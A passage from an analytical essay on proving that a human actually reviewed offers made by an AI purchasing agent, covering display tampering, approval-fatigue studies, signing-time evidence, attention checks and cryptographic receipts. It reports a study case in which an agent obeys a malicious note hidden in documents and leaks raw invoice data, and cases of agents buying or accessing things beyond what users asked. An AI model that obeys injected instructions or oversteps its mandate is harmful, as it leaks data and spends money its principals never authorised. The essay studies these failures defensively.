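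The model also leaves out some things, such as expiry times, and it doesn't cover free text that a person has allowed the agent to vary.

### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, according to the FBI, which blamed North Korea. Several people at Bybit had to sign before the money could move. They signed what they thought was a routine transfer, but the transaction gave the thieves control of the wallet.

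Bybit's signers used a web page from Safe, a wallet software company. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated for Bybit, found that someone had put malicious code into the page and that this code altered the transaction during signing. In its interim report, Sygnia said it had found no sign that Bybit's own systems had been compromised.

No AI agent was involved, but this is the same failure Tamarin finds when the page can't be trusted. The signatures were valid, and nobody had to steal a signing key. Requiring several signers didn't help, because they all relied on the same supplier's page. The two-approver rule for the valves would have the same weakness if the head of purchasing and the finance director both used the same approval page.

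### If the display or the phone is dishonest

Schrock calls misleading presentation "the gravest risk in this protocol". An earlier version of the draft claimed that a receipt proved the approver saw a faithful display. Schrock withdrew the claim after another engineer, Arun Thallapelly, pointed out that nobody can verify this later unless the evidence includes the displayed text.

The draft now requires three safeguards, depending on how much is at stake:

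1. The signing software must always generate the display from the exact record it hashes.
2. For high-value actions, the approval policy must include the template for the display. The signature then covers the template, so nobody can quietly change how the page presents a price.
3. Above a threshold that the organisation sets, the approver must also see the main details on a second display that the operator of the approval system doesn't control.

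The seller can also demand evidence of the displayed text. The seller's software can then use the optional hash of that text to check that the text matches the offer. The check fails if the evidence is missing, doesn't match or comes from a source that the seller doesn't already trust. Even a successful check doesn't prove that the text reached the physical screen.

These safeguards matter most when the company that runs the approval system is dishonest or has been hacked. Schrock warns that an operator that can't sign for the approvers could still get their genuine signatures by showing them the wrong action.

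The seller could provide the second display itself. When it sends the agent an offer, it might also text the terms directly to the head of purchasing: "10,000 valves, $41.50 each, reply by 17:00." If the approval page then showed a different price, the head of purchasing could notice. The seller must get the phone number from somewhere other than the agent, and the buyer may not welcome the contact because it uses an agent to handle the negotiation. But a text costs almost nothing, and the agent would have to interfere with two separate channels to hide the discrepancy.

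A compromised phone weakens even this safeguard. Malware might control both the approval page and the text messages, and could wait for the head of purchasing to touch the fingerprint sensor. Kodathala and colleagues exclude this case from their analysis. Android's protected prompt is supposed to cover it on phones that have the feature. On other phones, the head of purchasing needs to see the terms on a second device before approving a $415,000 order, or the seller can call the office and read them out.

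## Do people examine what they sign?

Even if the head of purchasing's phone is secure and its screen shows exactly what the signature will cover, the seller learns little from the confirmation if the head of purchasing doesn't read the screen. Researchers don't seem to have tested whether people read commercial offers before confirming them, but several studies from 2026 examine how people respond in a similar situation, when an AI agent asks them to approve an action.

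### Experiments on approving an agent's actions

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice when a harmless-looking request breaks their instructions in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an outside auditor only the summary totals of some invoices. The agent follows a malicious note among the documents and copies the raw invoice rows into the report. It then asks for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name is ordinary, so someone who sees only the request has no reason to refuse it.

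The 80 participants were unpaid volunteers. Each judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, for 960 decisions in total. There were four screens, and 20 people used each:

| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Comprehension score | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
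| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, which also more than doubled the time they took. The last screen only pointed out, without adding facts, that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. This seems to have helped, but the evidence is weak. After statistical adjustment, the rate at which people approved forbidden requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both screens, making 7 wrong approvals out of 30 with each.

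A similar statement for the valves might read, "The agent proposes to pay $44.50. The seller last offered $41.50, and you set a limit of $43." Showing these three prices together takes little effort, and the head of purchasing no longer has to remember the earlier offer.

Even with the best screen, though, people approved about a quarter of the forbidden requests. Sessions lasted only about 20 minutes, which left little time to get bored, and half the requests were forbidden. Altered offers are presumably much rarer in real negotiations, and rare problems are harder to spot. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues simulated baggage screening by having people look for tools in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

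In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a language model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as the rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

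The people who judged every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that went too far, or 40%. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each. But approving such a request doesn't prove that someone failed to read it. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but many travellers would welcome it.

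The third group's results matter for mandates. Its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had decided little in advance, and they then approved 133 of the 199 excessive requests that reached them (67%). Part of the difference from the group that judged everything may come from selection, because anyone who wrote "never" didn't get those requests. But selection can't explain all of it, because 60% of the third group's 245 excessive actions went ahead even when those that a rule blocked or allowed automatically are included, compared with 40% in the group that judged everything. Yan also kept recruiting for the third group after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomized.

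The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people didn't review the remaining requests more carefully. These people also reported having about as much control as the other groups. A head of purchasing who sincerely says "I keep a close eye on my agent" may therefore be no more attentive than one who doesn't say so.

### What happens at work

Software developers have more practice with approval requests than anyone else. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 commercial or widely used agent systems in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* and found that 15 ask for approval while the agent works.

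Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 47.7% said they read requests carefully;
- 33.6% said they skim them;
- 20.6% said they approve by default;
- 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

People probably overstate their care in a survey like this, but many described sensible rules for when to take more of it. About three quarters said they check more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent.

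Some people switch off approval requests. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm and the rest described possible attacks or weaknesses. Human review was part of the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request didn't tell the user what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). For instance, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file.

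These counts don't measure how often review fails, since people rarely post online about a mistake they caught in time. They do suggest that a tired approver switches off requests. In a negotiation, the equivalent would be letting software sign every confirmation, and the seller would still receive valid signatures.

Companies that make agents can measure approvals directly. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. Salerno and colleagues cite an earlier figure of 93%. Anthropic also says in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention.

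A 97% approval rate is weak evidence by itself, because a perfectly attentive user would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. The share of dangerous commands that people block is more informative. In a test that Hyrax reports in a summary of Anthropic's August announcement, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while an automatic classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

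Those numbers are worse than any in the two experiments, and the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it published the comparison to justify letting the classifier replace most requests. It would be good for an independent group to repeat the test.

Hyrax also reports that the same users reject 39% of plans, in which the agent sets out what it intends to do before starting. This hints that people read when a decision is large and rare, as a $415,000 purchase would be, though users may just find more to dislike in a plan than in a command.

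### Bank transfers and unread terms

Researchers studied similar failures long before AI agents. Banks began texting customers the details of each transfer with a code for approving it. If malware had changed the destination account, the customer was supposed to notice the wrong number in the message and withhold the code. In 2008, Mohammed AlZomai and colleagues tested this with volunteers using a simulated bank. A substantial share entered the code anyway, and volunteers missed the change more often when only a small part of the account number was different.

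This is the best older parallel to a confirmation on a phone, because the display was accurate and the customer had something to compare it with. It also suggests which terms the screen most needs to help people check. The head of purchasing would probably notice $4,150 a valve, but might well sign for $44.50 or a delivery date one digit off.

People do even worse with long terms and conditions. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen followed 48,154 visitors to the websites of 90 software companies and found that only one or two shoppers in a thousand opened the licence agreement. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 people to join an invented social network whose terms would have taken at least 15 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 51 seconds on them, and 98% missed a clause that took their first-born child as payment.

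A buyer has much better reasons to read the price of 10,000 valves than a student has to read a social network's terms, so nobody should apply the 98% figure to a purchase. But a contract for valves may run to sixty pages, and the buyer's likelihood of reading the warranty on page 48 is closer to that of reading a software licence than a price.

### What signing times proved in two scandals

In 2010, US courts learned that mortgage companies had been mass-producing affidavits, or sworn statements, in which the signer claimed to personally know the facts of a borrower's debt. Courts relied on them to let lenders take people's homes. Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of GMAC Mortgage, testified that he signed up to 10,000 documents a month.

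A simple upper limit applies to anyone who signs in bulk:

average time per document ≤ time worked / number of documents signed

Stephan had 168 working hours a month (21 eight-hour days), or about one minute per document if he did nothing else. That pace is suspicious but not conclusive, since an experienced clerk could compare a name and three sums with a database in a minute. The volume gave lawyers a reason to question him under oath. The decisive evidence was his testimony that he didn't read the affidavits in full and signed them without a notary present. His signatures and his authority to sign were genuine.

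In the second case, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that the health insurer Cigna used a system to flag claims in which the treatment didn't match a list of accepted diagnoses. The company's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that signing a batch of 50 took ten seconds. Cigna disputed the report and said that the system sped up payment for routine tests and didn't deny anyone care, because the review came after the treatment.

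Nobody can open a patient's file, read it and make a medical judgment in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors can't have reviewed most of these claims individually. Their signatures added almost nothing to the software's decisions. The software may still have applied Cigna's rules correctly, so the times don't prove that the refusals were wrong.

A signing time too short for reading the offer can rule out a review, but a longer one can't confirm it, since an approver who took ten minutes may have spent most of that time on something else.

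The number of documents was essential in both cases. The seller sees only one confirmation and can't know how many others the head of purchasing signed that day. An auditor with access to every confirmation under the same key could apply the formula above. A passkey would also make Cigna's batches harder to sign if the policy required a separate fingerprint for each claim. At three seconds per fingerprint, 300,000 claims would take 250 hours. That might discourage an insurer from pretending to review them, though the doctors could still sign each claim without reading it.

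### Devices meant to show attention

A firm could ask its approvers for more than a touch. The available checks measure different things, and an AI could complete several of them for the principal.

The simplest measure is a minimum viewing time. Schrock's *Authorization Evidence Chains* (2026), a companion to the receipts draft, describes a signed record of when the system issued a request, when the approver viewed it and when they approved it. The seller can set a minimum review time, say 60 seconds. An approval that comes in faster or lacks the required times counts as conflicting evidence. With a 60-second minimum, someone who reviews 40 offers a day would spend at least 40 minutes on them.

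Schrock concedes that the times come from the company operating the approval system and aren't an independent measurement of attention. An approver can open the offer and walk away. If an AI can operate the approval page, it can also wait 60 seconds. The code in Schrock's project applies the rule but doesn't show whether approvers read more when they have to wait.

Some older evidence suggests that obstacles help. In 2013, Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues tested computer security warnings that held people up until they had attended to the important text. In one experiment, participants got used to a dialog in which a certain field didn't matter, until that field contained critical information. People who faced an obstacle were two to three times as likely to make an informed decision as those who saw an ordinary dialog. But the experiment was short, and people who met the obstacle 40 times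 a day for a year might learn to get past it without thinking.

Questions about the terms come closer to measuring comprehension. Before signing, the approver might have to enter the total price or say who pays for delivery. This could take 20 or 30 seconds per offer, and somebody has to write different questions for each offer. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, the screens with higher comprehension scores also had fewer wrong approvals, so the answers probably track something useful. But even with the best screen, where the comprehension score was 82%, participants approved a quarter of the forbidden requests.

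Any current language model can answer such questions from the text of the offer. The head of purchasing could paste the page into a chatbot and copy the answers. A question about the buyer's own situation, such as why the firm needs the valves by Friday, would be harder to delegate. But the agent may know that too, and the seller couldn't check the answer.

Typing a summary takes a little more effort. "10,000 valves at $41.50, delivery extra" is six words and takes perhaps 15 seconds to type. An approver who writes it from memory must have picked out the main terms, but they could also copy it from the screen a word at a time. Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' work indirectly supports typed summaries, since one way they slowed people down was to make them interact with the key text. However, a language model can write the summary instantly, and the seller can't tell whether a person wrote it.

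Planted errors measure whether the approver catches a problem, which the other devices do not. Schrock's draft *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), on the IETF's site, recommends drills to which the approvers have consented in advance. The approval page would occasionally show $44.50 when the seller had offered $41.50, and the firm would record whether the head of purchasing objected. The software must ensure that a signature given in a drill can't authorize a purchase.

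Airports have long done something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage. The practice shows that drills can run for years as part of ordinary work, but Schrock gives no results for signed approvals. A firm also needs enough of them. Suppose the head of purchasing misses 30% of altered prices. The chance of passing every drill is:

- 0.7³ ≈ 34% with three drills;
- 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 3% with ten drills.

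Drills take little of the approver's time if they are rare, though they may annoy people and make them doubt genuine offers. They also make errors more common, which might help people notice real errors if the results from baggage searches carry over. An AI could pass a drill by comparing the displayed price with the seller's message. That may be fine for the buyer, who wants somebody or something to catch the error, but the seller would learn only that the buyer has a good checking process.

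The seller can't run these drills itself. If it sent an offer with a planted error and the buyer signed, the buyer would have good reason to suspect fraud.

Finally, the firm can monitor how people sign without asking them to do anything extra. The receipts draft suggests checking the distribution of signing times and the rate of refusals. Approvers aren't reviewing if most signatures arrive as fast as the system physically allows. If nobody ever refuses, either an earlier filter removes every bad request or the approval is a formality. Anthropic's 97% illustrates how hard it can be to tell which.

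Monitoring costs little, but Schrock recommends it to firms without making it part of the protocol, and cites no test of how well it detects careless approvers. It also becomes less useful once people know about it. A head of purchasing who signs everything at 16:55 could use software to send the confirmations at plausible intervals during the afternoon. Confirmation times can also reveal something about the buyer's position, so a firm may not want to share them with sellers.

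### Proving that somebody typed

The seller might at least want evidence that a person typed the summary. *Witnessd* (Condrey, 2026) proposes a way to provide this for documents in general. Condrey calls it a proof of process, meaning evidence that a physical activity produced the text.

While a person types, the software adds a delay of between 0.5 and 3 milliseconds to each keystroke, too short for anyone to notice. It calculates the delay in microseconds like this:

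delay = 500 + (HMAC(secret, keystroke data) mod 2,500)

HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key. The keystroke data include the number of the keystroke, the time, a hash of the document at that moment, the typing rhythm, the previous delay and the regions of the keyboard, but not the letters typed. Someone with the secret can recalculate every delay and compare it with the record.

A forger without the secret has a 1 in 2,500 chance of guessing each delay correctly. For 50 keystrokes, the chance of guessing every delay is (1/2,500)⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁷⁰. In Condrey's tests, all 1,000 genuine records passed and all 30,000 forgeries failed.

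We can learn little from these tests about a dishonest principal. The secret is on the head of purchasing's own computer, and Condrey acknowledges that someone with deep enough control of a computer can extract it and forge a record. The system has further layers to make this harder. For instance, it compares the keystrokes that reach the application with those the keyboard hardware reports, which exposes ordinary programs that simulate typing. It can also put a hash of the record in the Bitcoin blockchain to prove that the record existed by a certain time.

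Condrey aims to make a critic allege something specific that investigators can check, such as that an attacker controlled a named computer between 14:00 and 14:47. Condrey doesn't claim to prevent forgery, but a specific allegation would be useful in a dispute, where "somebody could have faked this" is easy to say about any record.

Condrey states that the system "attests to physical process, not cognitive origin", which is its main limitation as evidence of a review. A person who types out text written by an AI produces a valid record, and a dishonest firm can hire typists. If the head of purchasing has an assistant copy the agent's summary of each offer, the seller gets strong evidence that someone typed the summary, but no evidence that the head of purchasing reviewed the offer.

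Witnessd also uses calculations that must proceed one step at a time, so adding more computers doesn't make them faster. These could make a minimum viewing time more credible. If such a calculation started from the offer's hash and a fresh number from the seller, its result could show that roughly three minutes had passed before the buyer signed, and the seller wouldn't need to trust the operator's clock. But a computer can run the calculation whether or not the head of purchasing is looking at the offer.

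### Forty offers a day

Suppose the buyer's agent brings in 40 offers a day, and reviewing one properly takes three minutes. Reviewing them all takes 120 minutes, a quarter of an eight-hour day. If the head of purchasing can spare only half an hour, each offer gets 45 seconds. That's longer than the median decision in either experiment, but those participants didn't have to think about suppliers, stock levels or the price of brass.

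If the head of purchasing confirms only the five largest offers and the agent handles the rest under a mandate, the review takes 15 minutes at the same pace. Using the whole half hour would allow six minutes per offer. If the five largest offers average $300,000 and the other 35 average $20,000, the five are worth $1.5 million of the $2.2 million total, so reviewing an eighth of the offers covers about 68% of the money.

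Nobody knows at 10:00 whether the valve offer will be among the day's five largest, so the firm would have to set a threshold instead, perhaps $150,000, chosen so that about five offers a day exceed it. But three orders of $138,333 each would buy the same 10,000 valves without a confirmation, so the threshold should apply to the total from each seller over a week or a month.

The number of rounds also matters. If each of the five large negotiations goes through four offers, the head of purchasing has 20 confirmations to sign, and the work again takes an hour. It may make sense to confirm only the first serious offer and the final one, and let the agent haggle within a narrow range in between.

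The head of purchasing might not read the five offers, because in Yan's results people who received fewer requests approved more of the bad ones. However, the high rejection rate for plans in Hyrax's account suggests they would. The valve offer is probably more like a plan, since $415,000 is enough to get someone's attention, but this is a guess until someone tests it on buyers. Confirming fewer offers gives the head of purchasing time to read, and the firm could run a few drills to find out whether they do.

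If the valve seller knew about this arrangement, it would have better evidence of a review. A signature from someone who signs five offers a day is more likely to reflect a review than one from someone who signs forty. The 35 smaller sellers would get no confirmation, and the agent should tell them that it alone decides on their offers, since a claim that its principal is considering a $20,000 order would usually be false.

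## What a confirmation discloses, and what can be hidden

To get credit for confirming only its largest offers, the buyer's firm would have to tell the seller that its agent handles orders under $150,000 alone. Negotiators have good reason to object to disclosures like this. Evidence that an agent has consulted its principal tends to reveal who decides, when, how fast and sometimes within what limits.

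A seller can use most of what a receipt discloses. If it identifies the head of purchasing, the seller can phone them and bypass the agent. Two signatures on a $415,000 order suggest that large purchases need two approvers, and a seller in a hurry might split the order to avoid one of them. A fraudster who sees the receipt learns whose approval releases money and can send that person fake invoices.

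The buyer's price limit is the most expensive detail to reveal. If the seller sees the $43 limit in the buyer's mandate and raises its price from $41.50 to match, the buyer pays $15,000 more.

Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that signed receipts of an agent's actions can't safely go into a public log unless they are encrypted first.

### What hesitation reveals

Software with a fixed limit can refuse any price in the same fraction of a second, but people decide quickly when they have a clear preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent. Suppose two buyers refuse a price of $30. One values the goods at $35 and gives up a gain of $5, while the other values them at $50 and gives up $20. The buyer who gives up $20 will usually take longer to refuse, so a seller who times the refusal can guess which buyer it faces.

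*Decision Times Reveal Private Information in Strategic Settings* (Konovalov and Krajbich, 2023) tested this with 156 participants in two experiments. In each round, the buyer got a voucher value between 0 and 100 that the seller couldn't see. The seller named a price, and the buyer had 11 seconds to accept or refuse. After a refusal, the seller could name one more price, but a deal at that stage paid both sides 20% less.

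Buyers took longer to refuse prices that would have earned them more. In the experiment with 66 people, everyone later played the seller against recorded refusals and saw how long each buyer had taken. Fifty-seven of them tended to ask slower buyers for more. They earned an average of 14.1 units per refusal, compared with 11.6 for sellers in the earlier rounds, who hadn't seen the times.

In the experiment with 90 people, some sellers saw a message the moment the buyer decided. They didn't use this timing information in the first half of the session, but in the second half they earned 13.7 units after a refusal, compared with 10.7 for sellers who couldn't see the timing. Buyers earned less when sellers could see the timing (18.4 units compared with 21.1), though that difference could be chance. Buyers also answered faster when they knew the seller could see their timing, but their response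 times still reflected how good the price was.

The pattern also seems to hold in real negotiations, which take hours. Cotet, Zhao and Krajbich (2025) analysed 1.02 million eBay exchanges in *Deliberation during online bargaining reveals strategic information*. Sellers' median time to refuse rose from 1.3 to 1.8 hours as offers rose from almost nothing to 70% of the list price. For buyers, the time to refuse a counteroffer rose from about 3 hours when the seller had barely lowered the price to 5.6 hours when the seller had matched the buyer's own offer. Sellers who took longer to refuse an offer were also more likely to accept the next one.

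These are correlations, so Cotet and colleagues also made 3,586 offers themselves, mostly for cheap trading cards, and deliberately varied the prices. Sellers accepted high offers faster, as expected. They also refused high offers more slowly, but in the main analysis that effect was small enough to be due to chance. The evidence about refusals, which matter most to the valve seller, is therefore weaker outside the laboratory.

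Nobody has run such an experiment with signed confirmations. Without a signed confirmation, the valve seller can infer little from a three-hour delay, because the head of purchasing may have been in a meeting or the agent may have held the offer back. A signed record of when the head of purchasing opened the offer and when they answered removes much of this uncertainty. If the record shows that they opened the $41.50 offer and declined it nine minutes later, the seller has better evidence of a review, and a reason to think that the price was tempting and a small cut would be enough.

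### Keys and receipts that outlast the deal

If the head of purchasing uses one key with every supplier, the signatures on all the confirmations verify against the same public key. Two valve sellers who compare confirmations can tell that the same person is bargaining with both, and at what prices.

Old confirmations also remain informative. A seller that holds last year's signed refusals at $43.30, $43.20 and $43.10, followed by an acceptance at $43.00, can make a good guess at the buyer's limit this year. In the June 2026 version of his IETF draft, Schrock promised that anyone could verify a receipt offline "forever". An arbitrator may need permanent verification, but it also helps a competitor who buys the seller's business or a thief who copies its files.

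The signature lets the seller prove the buyer's prices to strangers, not just claim to know them. Some signature schemes prevent this by convincing only one chosen recipient, because that recipient could have produced the signature too. But such a signature wouldn't convince an arbitrator either, and settling disputes is one of the main reasons to sign.

Using a separate key for each seller prevents sellers from linking a principal's confirmations just by comparing keys. Wang does something similar for payments by deriving a new address for each transaction from a master secret and a label. Without the secret, nobody can tell from the addresses alone that they belong to the same owner. But the owner eventually moves the money back to a main account, which links the addresses, and timing and amounts may link them too.

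The valve buyer has the same difficulty. Each seller needs to know which company will owe the $415,000, and that company's name links the negotiations even if it uses a different key for each one. Separate keys are more useful against outsiders who read a public log. The buyer must also prove to each seller that its key is in the approver directory without showing the other entries, because the full directory would list all its keys under one name.

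### Hashes that anyone can guess

Logging only the SHA-256 hash of a price doesn't hide the price. The hash can't be reversed, but an outsider can hash every plausible price and see which one matches. There are 401 prices from $40.00 to $44.00 in one-cent steps, and a laptop can hash all of them in far less than a second. Hashing the entire offer record doesn't help if the outsider knows or can guess the item, quantity and hours.

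The remedy is a salt, a random number that the buyer adds before hashing:

*h* = SHA-256(salt followed by price)

With a 128-bit salt, an outsider would have to try 401 × 2¹²⁸ combinations, or about 10⁴¹. The buyer gives the salt to anyone entitled to check the price. Each price needs its own salt. If the buyer reuses one, equal prices produce equal hashes, and anyone who has already received the salt can find the other prices by trying all 401. A salted entry still reveals that something happened at 10:07.

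A related rule in AP2 covers the hash of the seller's signed terms. The seller must use a signature method that gives a different result each time, so that nobody can compile a table of known hashes. AP2 names ECDSA as a suitable method, but some ECDSA software calculates an input from the message instead of choosing it at random, so the same terms produce the same hash.

Publishing a mandate can also reveal the user's limits to the other party. In Nelson's draft *Agent Delegation Receipts*, the user publishes the signed mandate, including its scope and time window, to an append-only log before the agent starts work. If a valve buyer published a $43 limit in readable form, or as an unsalted hash, the seller could learn it before naming a price.

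### Showing only part of a mandate

Selective disclosure means showing some fields of a signed credential while hiding the rest. The buyer's software gives each field its own salt and hashes the two together, and the buyer signs the list of hashes. The agent later reveals the salt and value of each field it wants to show. The seller hashes them, checks that the results are in the signed list, and learns nothing about the other fields except how many there are.

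AP2's mandates use this technique, and its agents may reveal only the fields that a recipient needs. The agent can therefore hide which other sellers the buyer has approved. It can't hide the price limit, because the seller has to see $43.00 to check that $41.50 is below it. The agent has already accepted the price by then, so the disclosure doesn't affect this deal, but the seller will know the limit when the buyer orders again.

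A buyer can keep a price limit hidden by signing many small statements instead of the limit itself. Some digital driving licences already include a field such as "over 18", so that a bar needn't see the date of birth. For the valves, the mandate could contain 41 hidden fields, one for every ten cents from $40.00 to $44.00, each marked "yes" or "no". To support an acceptance at $41.50, the agent reveals only the "yes" for that price. The list needs a field for every price, including those above the limit, because otherwise the seller could infer the limit from the number of hashes.

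Two sellers who receive the same mandate can still recognise it by its signature and hashes. The buyer would need to sign a fresh copy, with new salts, for each seller to prevent this.

### Later, sealed or second-hand evidence

The buyer can hide its hesitation by releasing answers at fixed times. In some rounds, Konovalov and Krajbich revealed every answer only when the 11 seconds were up, and the sellers' next prices then showed no detectable relation to how long the buyers had taken. If the valve buyer's answers all go out on the hour, the seller can't tell a refusal signed at 10:02 from one signed at 10:50.

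Releasing answers hourly means the seller waits up to an hour longer. The buyer must also keep exact times out of the signed message and delay the log entry, since a seller watching the log would otherwise see the answer arrive at 10:07. A refusal that misses the 11:00 release and goes out at noon still looks slow.

Random delays are less reliable. Wang's software waits a random time between 2.8 and 5.2 hours (four hours, plus or minus up to 30%) before moving money back to the main account. The same method would obscure the timing of a single answer from the valve buyer, but a seller who deals with the buyer every week could average the timing of many answers and recover much of the pattern.

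The buyer's firm can encrypt the evidence instead of delaying it. It would log the encrypted version of the detailed record (who opened the offer, for how long, and under what limit) at 10:07 and decrypt it only in a dispute. The log prevents the firm from rewriting the record in the meantime.

Figuera's protocol, Sello, shows how confidential receipts can work in a public log, although its purpose is to let owners check on their own agents. The service that an agent contacts signs a receipt of what the service observed. It encrypts the contents with the public key of the agent's owner, so only the owner can read them. The agent can't substitute a different key, because the signed token that authorises the agent includes the owner's key.

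Part of each receipt stays readable, including a reference to the service's signing key and a hash of the agent's token. Anyone could therefore count the receipts for one token and see which services issued them. If the valve buyer's agent used the same token with five sellers, anyone reading the log could link all five to that token, even though every price was secret. Using a separate token for each seller would prevent this.

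Sealed evidence is also weak in a dispute because the buyer holds the key and could refuse to open an embarrassing record or claim to have lost the key. The contract could let the arbitrator assume that an unopened record would hurt the buyer's case, or the parties could deposit a copy of the key with a third party. The buyer should also seal the viewing times and the limit separately, so that it can prove one without revealing the other.

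A neutral third party can give the seller an answer straight away. An auditor, for example, might inspect the approval system and tell the seller only that the head of purchasing opened the offer. Some services for settling insurance claims have gone further by taking a secret figure from each side and announcing a settlement if the figures are close enough. But the third party has to see everything. If it serves many buyers, it accumulates their limits, which sellers would pay for and thieves would want. Both sides also have to trust that it favours neither.

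### Proving that an offer lies within a limit

A zero-knowledge proof could replace that third party with a calculation. It shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement would be "the buyer has signed a limit of at least $41.50".

One common method works on the difference between the limit and the price. In cents, this is 4,300 − 4,150 = 150. The agent shows that the difference is the sum of some of the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256, each used at most once:

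150 = 128 + 16 + 4 + 2

The seller checks an encrypted form of the equation and doesn't see which numbers the agent used. If the limit were $41.00, the difference would be −50. No such sum equals −50, so the agent couldn't produce a valid proof.

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, outlines how to do this for complete policies. Each condition becomes an expression that equals zero if the condition holds and is positive if it doesn't. Adding the expressions gives zero only if every condition holds. A simple policy for the valves would be:

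(quantity − 10,000)² + *r* = 0

where *r* is 0 if the price is within the limit and 1 otherwise. An order for 9,000 valves gives at least 1,000,000, so it fails. For alternatives, Gabbay multiplies the expressions, because a product is zero as soon as one factor is.

Gabbay warns that such a proof doesn't show that the policy is the right one. The valve seller should also insist that the proof show the buyer signed the hidden limit. Otherwise, a compromised agent could make up a limit and prove that the offer was below it.

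Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández (2026), in *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents*, specify what the recipient of such a proof would still see:

- an identifier for the agent;
- a hash of the request;
- a hash of the circumstances, such as the level of risk;
- an identifier for the version of the policy;
- a nonce and a time.

Several of these could leak information. The policy identifier is a hash of the policy's code and version number, so if a buyer writes "$43" into the code, someone could try to find that figure with the same 401 guesses as before. A new policy identifier halfway through a negotiation also suggests that the buyer has changed its instructions. The design calls for a random number in the agent's identifier, but the prototype leaves it out. The same agent therefore has the same identifier in every proof, and two sellers could work out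 that they are dealing with the same agent. Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández acknowledge this simplification.

The prototype uses a proof system called Groth16, which needs a one-time setup. Anyone who keeps the secret numbers from the setup can forge proofs. A seller should therefore reject proofs if the buyer's side ran the setup alone.

### Finding the limit with six questions

Even a perfect zero-knowledge proof reveals whether the statement is true, and a seller who gets enough such answers can work out the limit. Suppose the seller knows that the limit is one of the 41 prices from $40.00 to $44.00 in ten-cent steps, and the agent will prove, for any price the seller names, whether it is within the limit. The seller asks about a price near the middle of the remaining range each time:

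| Price tested | Within the limit? | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|
| $42.00 | Yes | 21, from $42.00 to $44.00 |
| $43.00 | Yes | 11, from $43.00 to $44.00 |
| $43.50 | No | 5, from $43.00 to $43.40 |
| $43.20 | No | 2, $43.00 and $43.10 |
| $43.10 | No | 1, $43.00 |

This search takes five answers, and no such search needs more than six, because six yes-or-no answers can distinguish 2⁶ = 64 values. Finding the limit to the cent would take at most nine answers. The 41 hidden fields in a mandate have the same weakness. The agent can't avoid this by proving only the "yes" answers, because the seller will take silence as "no".

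The buyer can make these questions more expensive by having its agent respond only to binding offers. To ask about $42.00, the seller must then commit to selling at that price. If the agent accepts, the negotiation ends and the buyer pays $10,000 less than its limit.

But a seller can start above the buyer's limit and lower its price in small steps. If it offers $44.00 and comes down ten cents at a time, its eleventh offer is $43.00. An agent with a $43.00 limit that takes the first offer within it will pay the full $43.00. Refused offers only delay the seller. Binding offers therefore protect the buyer only if the agent sometimes refuses prices within its limit or stops negotiating after a few rounds.

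The safest rule is to send a proof only with an acceptance. Accepting $41.50 already implies that the buyer can pay $41.50, so the proof reveals nothing more about the buyer's limit. But the seller then has no proof while it waits for an answer, which is when it wants to know whether the agent is really consulting anyone.

For the waiting period, the agent could prove only that $41.50 is above the price it may accept alone. The seller would learn that the agent needs approval under that mandate, but not how high the buyer would go. The seller would discover the agent's $40 limit by asking repeatedly, but that is much less useful to the seller than the $43.

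### When silence counts against the buyer

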